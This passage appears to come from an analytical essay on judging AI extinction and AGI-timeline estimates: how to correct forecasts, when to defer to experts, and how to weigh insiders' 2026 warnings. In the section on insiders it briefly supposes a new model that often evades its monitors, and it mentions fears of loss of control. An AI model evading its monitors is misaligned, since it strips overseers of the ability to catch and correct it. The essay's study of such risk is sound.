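The correction matters much less for estimates that aren't close to zero. With the same 90% chance that the argument is sound and the same 5% fallback, an estimate of 50% falls to 45.5%, while an estimate of 0.38% more than doubles. A second, independent argument also reduces the correction. If a sceptic has two such arguments for 0.38%, each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the estimate rises only to 0.43%.

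Choosing the fallback is the hardest part, because it is the probability of disaster if the best available argument fails. The 5% used here is probably too high for extinction, since the researchers' survey question also covered disempowerment. People without a survey might pick 1% or 5% because it sounds modest.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this habit in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). Some people argue that humanity's future could be so valuable that even a 1% chance of such a future would make it a priority. Thorstad replies that anyone can invent high-stakes scenarios, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Many of these scenarios contradict one another, so most must have tiny probabilities, and a claim needs evidence before it deserves as much as 1%. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticised, answered that his 1% only illustrated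 how expected value works, and that the claims he was defending were far more credible than the carols. Even if Yetter-Chappell is right, anyone who uses 5% as a fallback should be able to say where it came from.

Ord and colleagues were correcting physicists' reports, which couldn't include the chance that their own calculations were mistaken. A superforecaster who says 0.38% may already have allowed for the chance of being wrong. If so, a reader who applies the formula corrects for it a second time.

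### Answers that are almost two years old

AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers in December 2024, 21 months before publishing them. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 before seeing any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio.hu mentions the delay but doesn't treat the results as less important because of it. That is reasonable for studying how opinion has changed since 2016, but the delay does make the results less useful for learning what researchers think now.

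Extending the survey's own trend doesn't reliably correct for the 21 months between the latest answers and their publication. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 round, and five years earlier in the 14 months after it. Over 21 months, the slower pace would move the latest date from 2042 to about 2034, while the faster pace would move it to 2022, two years before the researchers answered.

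The news since then is hard to turn into a number of years. In November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones says that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it considered the data commercially sensitive. The article also describes the people giving the strongest warnings as a small community. Moving the survey's forecast date to match their statements would replace the views of 1,580 researchers with those of a few people who were already worried.

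Newer forecasts fall on both sides of the old survey's 2042, so they don't settle the direction of the correction either. In October 2026, the median for Metaculus's harder AGI question was November 2030. The LEAP experts, answering in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The definitions also differ. It seems better to report all three forecasts with their dates and definitions than to invent an up-to-date version of the oldest.

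### The case against correcting

Correcting a forecast can count the same evidence twice if the forecaster has already adjusted for it. Steinhardt quotes a participant in the 2022 tournament who had seen the first results of Steinhardt's forecasting contest and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" Anyone who raises that person's forecast because of the contest is repeating the forecaster's own correction. The tournament's AI forecasts were still too low, so participants overall had adjusted too little. But a reader who sees only the median forecast can't tell how much they had already adjusted.

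The reasons for correcting an estimate can also overlap. Suppose someone moves an estimate from 2042 to 2027, taking off five years because forecasters have underestimated AI, five because they expect the next survey to give an earlier date, and five because the current survey's answers are old. All three corrections may come from the same observation that AI has improved faster than researchers expected.

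Corrections are also easy to bend towards a preferred answer. Depending on which fallback in the table is used, 0.38% becomes anything from 0.2% to 10%, and a determined reader could defend most of the choices. Someone can cite the MATH results to support earlier dates or driverless taxis to support later ones. Ord and colleagues warn that people who build risk models tend to reach the answer they hoped for, and people who correct others' estimates are no less likely to do so. Extremizing has a similar weakness, since the best power is known only after the questions resolve.

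The most general objection to correcting an estimate is that it brings back the personal judgement the outside view was meant to limit. Kahneman's textbook committee could easily have found reasons to expect to finish sooner than the other teams. Any correction whose size comes from intuition leaves room for the same mistake.

Leaving an estimate unchanged is also a judgement. A reader who uses 0.38% as published assumes either that the superforecasters' reasoning can't fail or that they have allowed for this correctly. A correction is worth making when its size can be worked out from a known error or from many resolved questions of the same type. For example, AI Digest gave its respondents an outdated figure for AI companies' revenue, and anyone could work out roughly how much that had lowered the forecasts. In most other cases, including dates for AGI, it is better to quote the original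 figure and describe the doubt in words.

### Recording a correction

Anyone who corrects an estimate should write down the original figure, the correction, the reason for it and how they chose its size. The table gives these details for two of the estimates above.

| | AI extinction by 2100 | Even chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 0.38% (superforecasters' median, 2022) | 2042 (AI researchers' combined forecast, December 2024) |
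| Correction | Up 0.46 percentage points | None |
| Reason | The reasoning may be unsound | The answers are old, but newer forecasts disagree about the direction |
| Source of the size | 10% chance of a flaw (a guess); 5% fallback (AI researchers' 2023 median, which includes disempowerment) | |
| Figure to use | 0.84% | 2042, quoted with its date |

Someone who rejects the 10% or the 5% can then replace it without losing the original estimate. The record also shows when two corrections have the same reason, in which case one should probably be removed.

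It helps to choose the size of a correction before calculating the result, and to apply the same rule to an estimate from the other side of the debate. A reader who allows a 10% chance of error in the superforecasters' reasoning should allow at least as much for someone who is 99% sure of disaster. With the same 5% fallback, the 99% estimate falls to about 90%. Ord and colleagues suggest a more formal check, in which one team estimates the risk, a second tries to show that it is real, and the two teams repeatedly criticise each other's work.

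Nobody can check a correction to an extinction estimate against the outcome, but people can practise on forecasts that resolve within a year or two, such as those of test scores and company revenues. If they record each forecast before and after correction and compare the Brier scores, they will find out whether their corrections usually help.

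## Whether to defer to expert opinion on AI

Someone who has a survey median or a forecaster's estimate, corrected or not, still has to decide how far to defer to the people who produced it. Kokotajlo pointed out that the good record of reference class forecasting is not evidence for deference. Deference needs its own justification, which people have long debated.

### The argument for deferring

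Philosophers usually start with a disagreement between two people who are equally good at judging a question. In the basic case, as the blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes it, the two match in intelligence, rationality, knowledge and starting assumptions, yet they reach different answers.

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) makes the strongest case for deferring. He imagines Adam and Beatrice disagreeing about whether a tree is an oak. They know all of each other's arguments, but Adam still says 80% and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knows only that they are equally reliable should say 60%, because nothing favours either of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 60% too. If Adam stayed a little higher because he found the shape of the leaves so convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice, since his 80% already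 takes them into account.

By the same reasoning, people who know more should get more weight. If two people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too early or too late, the most accurate average weights each answer by one over the square of its typical error. Suppose a reader's guesses about dates are typically wrong by 20 years and an expert's by 10. The weights are then 1/400 and 1/100, so the reader's guess gets a fifth of the total. If the reader says 2060 and the expert says 2040, the combined date is 2044. When the expert is far more accurate, Lewis compares the reader's guess to a sundial that adds practically nothing when an atomic clock is available.

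Lewis's practical rule is to find the group of people best placed to answer a question and believe them if they agree. If they disagree, nobody should be confident of any answer. People often object that the experts are biased or have a bad record, to which Lewis replies, "How are you better?" For example, AI researchers greatly underestimated how soon AI would solve competition mathematics problems. That is a reason to trust them less, but it favours a reader's own forecast only if the reader would have done better.

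Lewis similarly says that people who think they have noticed something the experts missed should show it to the experts and see whether any of them change their minds. He also looked at people with a reputation for being right when the experts were wrong, and judged that their bold guesses came true more often than chance would predict but less than half the time.

### When splitting the difference goes wrong

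Lewis stipulates that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable, but in real disagreements, the other person's answer can be evidence about how reliable they are. The philosopher David Christensen gave the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. If one gets $43 and the other $45, both should become less confident. But if one of them gets $450, more than the whole bill, the other can safely conclude that their friend has made a mistake.

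People on both sides of the argument about AI risk dismiss each other's estimates as obviously wrong, as a diner would dismiss a $450 share of a bill that totals less than that. Anyone can check the share against the total, but someone who calls a 10% chance of extinction absurd is usually relying on the same judgement that is in dispute.

Averaging can also be wrong when people have separate evidence. Lewis gives an example in which two people each see a different one of two coins and have to say how likely it is that both are heads. Each sees a head and says 50%. Once they hear each other's answers, they should both say 100%, since anyone who had seen a tail would have said 0%. Each person's answer is valuable evidence for the other, but averaging the two answers would leave them both at 50%.

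Lewis admits that his view is unpopular among the philosophers who study disagreement, so his own rule implies that he should defer to them and give up the view. He exempts the rule from itself, a move he calls inelegant, and points out that many other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves.

### The argument against deferring

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a book-length attack on this kind of modesty. He agrees that some experts deserve almost complete deference. His best example is short-term share prices, which thousands of skilled people compete to predict. They find out quickly whether they were right, and they can make a fortune by trading on an error, which also corrects it. An amateur who thinks a large company's shares are obviously too cheap should therefore assume they have missed something.

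Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he thought was harming the economy by creating too little money. Its governors received no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who knew better could neither correct the policy nor profit from the mistake. He therefore saw no reason to assume the bank was right just because economists ran it, and he believed its critics. He reports that growth picked up after new leaders adopted a policy like the one he favoured.

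Readers disputed this example. One pointed out that between 1992 and 2007 Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, not much less than the 2.0% in the United States, and that unemployment stayed low. Another noted that Yudkowsky had taken his view from economists with good records, so a modest person could have reached the same conclusion by deferring to them.

His general point doesn't depend on Japan. Yudkowsky lists three reasons why a group of capable people may do a bad job:

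- the people who make the decisions don't benefit from good ones;
- the people who know better can't prove it to those who decide;
- everyone is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone.

In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls trust in experts "blind" if a person would have given it whether or not the experts deserved it. His example is people who would never try filling their house with bright lights to treat winter depression, because they assume that if it worked, a researcher would already have tested it. After lightboxes failed to help his wife, he put up 130 bulbs and her symptoms mostly went away. One patient's recovery is weak evidence for the treatment, but trying it cost only about $600. Deference can become an excuse not to think when it stops people from running a cheap test themselves.

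Yudkowsky doesn't recommend trusting oneself as a rule either. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke, but it was her first migraine, and he assumes the nurses had recognised it. A dermatologist, however, failed to cure his dandruff, and he cured it himself years later after searching online. He concludes that people should judge how competent the experts are on each question, and warns that anyone who looks for reasons to dismiss experts will always find some.

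Expert forecasts of AGI do badly on his test. AI Impacts paid its respondents the same $50 whatever they answered, and a researcher whose date is wrong by 20 years will suffer no consequences. This removes one reason to trust the answers, but it doesn't show whether the dates are too early or too late. Most readers have no better incentives than the researchers do, so Lewis's question still applies to them.

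Yudkowsky thinks it is much easier to tell which side of an expert dispute is right than to become an expert, just as it is easier to pick the winner of a long race than to win it. He chose among economists partly by watching whose short-term predictions came true. There are far fewer such predictions to check for AGI. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* tried to compare Yudkowsky's record with that of Ajeya Cotra, the forecasting researcher. In 2020 her median date for transformative AI was 2050, while in 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Neither date has arrived, and the commenter didn't think it obvious that her forecast had aged worse than his.

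### Who the experts are

Someone who wants to defer to experts still has to choose which ones. Lewis gives the example of a person in the early 1940s asking whether anyone would soon build a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes.

Deferring to experts on AI is difficult because it is unclear which group has the relevant expertise. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), argued that no established field studied when transformative AI would arrive. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Davidson's report and several others on the subject. Those reports drew on neuroscience, economics, history, probability theory and computer science, and no job or qualification covers all of these. He compared the work to predicting an election, which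 is different from studying how governments work.

Karnofsky didn't want to rely on AI researchers alone. He saw signs in their survey answers that they hadn't thought very hard about the question. He also thought asking people who build AI to forecast its arrival was like asking solar power or oil companies to forecast climate change. In his view, people who build AI know part of the answer, but forecasting is a separate skill.

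AI forecasting is more of a field now than it was in 2021. Epoch AI, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute all employ people to measure or forecast AI progress. But Sarma and colleagues still call the methods immature, and report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts Amodei's prediction of 2026 or 2027 with the median of 2045 that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave for the automation of all remote work. The milestones differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of almost 20 years.

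A reader who follows Lewis's rule should have little confidence in any particular date. Karnofsky agreed that there was no consensus but didn't think people should wait for one. If AI is coming soon, a field of experts might form too late to help. And if everyone ignored ideas that lacked expert support, no new idea could ever gain it. He accepted that acting early carries some risk of self-delusion. His argument about what to work on and prepare for is compatible with Lewis's argument about what to believe, because a person can spend a year checking an idea they think is probably wrong.

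### Knowing how to build AI and knowing how to forecast it

Psychologists have studied when experience makes someone's judgement trustworthy. Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of confident professionals, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions in seconds without knowing how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out why their opinions of experts differed so much, and found that they mostly agreed. People develop skilled intuition when the situation contains regular patterns and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. People who pick shares or predict distant political events may have just as much experience but have had little chance to learn from it.

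Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to skill, and that professionals can be skilled at one task but not another without noticing the difference.

AI research meets both conditions for some questions. An engineer who changes how a model learns may see the effect within days, and can repeat this hundreds of times. The results also follow patterns, such as fairly steady improvement from more computing power. The engineer's hunch about whether the next change will work therefore deserves a lot of weight. But the same engineer has never seen AGI arrive and can't practise predicting it. They may feel as sure about AGI as about the next change, because they have never seen their AGI predictions fail.

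A well-known study, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, seemed to confirm that building AI doesn't help people forecast it. From a collection of public statements about AI made since 1950, Armstrong and Sotala took 95 and assigned each a single date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates fell roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

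Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that the published data did not record who was an expert. The two seem to have misread a column about how each person had justified their prediction, and Grace wrote that they agreed with her. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, the groups did differ. People working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, while most people outside the field gave later ones.

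Another weakness of the collection is that people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce a date than people who expect it in 200 years. A difference between groups also doesn't show which is more accurate. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought AGI was close. The study therefore can't support either side, although people still cite it as evidence that experts know no more than anyone else. The 2022 tournament is better evidence. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress in it, but the superforecasters underestimated it more.

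### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 left readers to decide how far to defer to insiders. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build systems they could not fully control. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quotes his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

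One statement covered the roughly four years left in the decade, and Hubinger's covered the next ten years. The newspaper's summary combined them into a chance of more than 10% "this decade", which neither man had said.

Other prominent people gave very different figures. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists several:

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
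| Elon Musk | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% to 20% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

Some of these people may mean extinction, while others may mean a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess".

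Insiders have evidence that outsiders lack, from unreleased models and internal tests. If Hubinger said that a new model often evades its monitors, outsiders would have good reason to believe him. But whether this would lead to extinction also depends on whether AI could act in the physical world without human help, and whether governments and companies would fix problems in time. Optimists rely mainly on these two points, and working at Anthropic gives no special knowledge of either.

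How a warning reached the public also matters. Suppose 5% of a company's researchers would speak out if the danger were serious, and 1% would do so even if it were not. If a journalist picks one researcher at random and that person gives a warning, the odds of serious danger rise fivefold. A warning from a researcher who comes forward unprompted is weaker evidence. In a company with 100 researchers, the chance that at least one speaks out is 99% if the danger is serious and 63% if it isn't, so the odds rise only about 1.6 times. With 1,000 researchers, somebody would almost certainly speak out either way, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from a single warning. The number who agree is more informative. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some founders, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. An anonymous poll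 of all technical staff would be better still, because it would also count those who disagree.

Support from other experts adds less than it seems to. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, so he belongs to the same circle as the people he was supporting. Hinton had also been giving warnings for years. Support from a former sceptic would have been stronger evidence.

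Insiders' jobs, friends and money can bias their estimates in either direction.

| Influence | Why estimates may be too high | Why estimates may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of job | People who fear AI are more likely to work on making it safe | People who think the risk is unacceptable refuse to join, or leave |
| Social circle | Worried colleagues reinforce one another | Working on AI every day makes it feel normal |
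| Money | Warnings make the product sound powerful, and strict rules could keep out new competitors | Staff who own shares could lose money if governments restrict AI |

Financial interest poorly explains Coxon's warning, since he gave up his job. It may better explain warnings from companies, and the Los Angeles Times mentions cynics who suspect the largest ones of inviting regulation to protect their lead. But people who play down the risk can have interests too. LeCun runs an AI company, and some of the industry leaders who oppose new rules have ties to the White House.

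Nobody can tell which way these influences bias insiders' estimates overall, so they are a reason to give the estimates less weight but not to raise or lower them. Because of the same problem, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

### How deference feeds on itself

If people report opinions they partly took from others, the next person to defer will count some views more than once. In Lewis's first example, Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and tells people 60%. Charlie privately thinks 40%. If he averages that with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60%, he gets 60%. The average of the three private views is only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's view one and a half times.

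The error grows as more people join. Suppose everyone after Charlie also privately thinks 40% but reports the average of their own view and all earlier reports.

| People so far | Average of their private views | What the latest person reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 53% | 60% |
| 10 | 44% | 60% |
| 100 | 40% | 60% |

Adam says 80%, and the other 99 people say 60% although they privately think 40%. His opinion has dominated only because he spoke first. A pollster would hear only the stated figures and might conclude that opinion was remarkably settled.

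When people give yes-or-no opinions in turn, they can all end up repeating the first few, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose people are announcing whether they think a warning is sound. Each has independently reached a private conclusion that has a two-thirds chance of being right, and announces it unless the earlier announcements outweigh it. If the first two people agree, the third should join them even if their own conclusion differs, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same, since the third person's announcement adds no information. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again. The first two are both right 4/9 of the time and both wrong 1/9 of the time, so the crowd ends up wrong one time in five. If 101 people had announced their private conclusions instead, the majority would almost always have been right.

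Everyone in this example behaves sensibly, and each person after the first two is more likely to be right than if they had ignored the others. The group does worse because their private conclusions never become public. A reader commenting on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described a similar result from an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. The more each person leans towards the average of the earlier guesses, the longer the crowd takes to reach the true weight.

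Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers. One is the probability a person reaches from the arguments and evidence alone, often called their independent impression. The other is their final view after accounting for other people's views. Beatrice would say that the tree looks to her 40% likely to be an oak, and that she would bet at 60%. Other people should use her 40% when they combine opinions, while she should act on the 60%.

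The economist Scott Sumner, one of the critics Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan, does something similar. Lewis quotes him as saying that economists like him should reach their own conclusions independently of the consensus, but that if someone made him dictator he should carry out the consensus policy. Separating one's own conclusions from the policy one would carry out also answers the complaint that a community of modest people would never discover anything, because its members can spend years developing an idea they think is probably wrong.

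Some people who forecast AI already separate their own view from the forecast they reach after deferring to other experts. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, then added that deferring to other experts did not make the forecast much later. Readers can therefore treat the figure as mostly the commenter's own. A survey that asks for a single probability doesn't show how much respondents deferred, and those who have read earlier surveys may be partly repeating the old results. AI Impacts could find out how much this matters by asking for forecasts both with and without deference.

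The separation is never complete, because people learn most of their arguments from others. Two employees who read the same internal memo may both report honest independent impressions and still share its errors. But reporting the two numbers separately helps keep people from counting a conclusion again just because someone has repeated it.

### How much weight to give experts on different questions

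How much a reader should defer to experts depends on whether anyone has had a chance to learn the answers to similar questions and whether the experts would do better than the reader.

| Question | Feedback so far | How much to defer |
|---|---|---|
| What can a current AI system do, and how does it fail? | Days or weeks | Almost entirely, to people who build or test such systems, preferably including some outside the company |
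| What will test scores or revenues be next year? | About a year | Mostly, to forecasters with a record on the same kind of question |
| How quickly will businesses adopt AI? | Years, mainly from other technologies | Partly, to economists and people who know the industry |
| When will AGI arrive? | None | Enough to avoid confidence in a single date |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | None | Enough to avoid extreme confidence, but not enough to adopt anyone's number |
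| How much risk is acceptable? | No answer is correct | Very little, because this depends on what people value |

Large questions often contain several of these smaller ones. Lewis suggests working out for oneself how the parts fit together, and deferring on each part to the people who know about it. His example is the early debate about space travel. Astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on how much acceleration a spacecraft needed, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. Similarly, no single group's answer to "will AI kill everyone?" uses all the relevant knowledge, so someone estimating the risk could ask machine learning researchers what AI will be able to do, biologists how hard it is to make a dangerous virus, and specialists in government how quickly states would respond.

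Expert opinion on extinction is still a reason to doubt extreme estimates. A reader who is 99% sure of disaster disagrees with superforecasters, most AI researchers and apparently even Hubinger, whose stated estimate is only "above 10%". A reader who puts the chance at one in a billion disagrees with nearly everyone who has studied the question and given a number. Either reader would need to explain what so many people have missed. But expert opinion isn't enough to choose between 0.4% and 10%, because large groups of capable people hold each view and none has shown that it can forecast such events.

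Giving experts little weight on that question is no reason for readers to give their own opinions more. Someone who has spent an afternoon on AI risk has no better feedback than Hubinger or a superforecaster, and knows less. Readers who only need an opinion can quote the range of estimates. Those who are choosing a career or writing a law have reason to study the arguments, write down their own probability before looking at anyone else's, and then record how far other people's estimates moved it.
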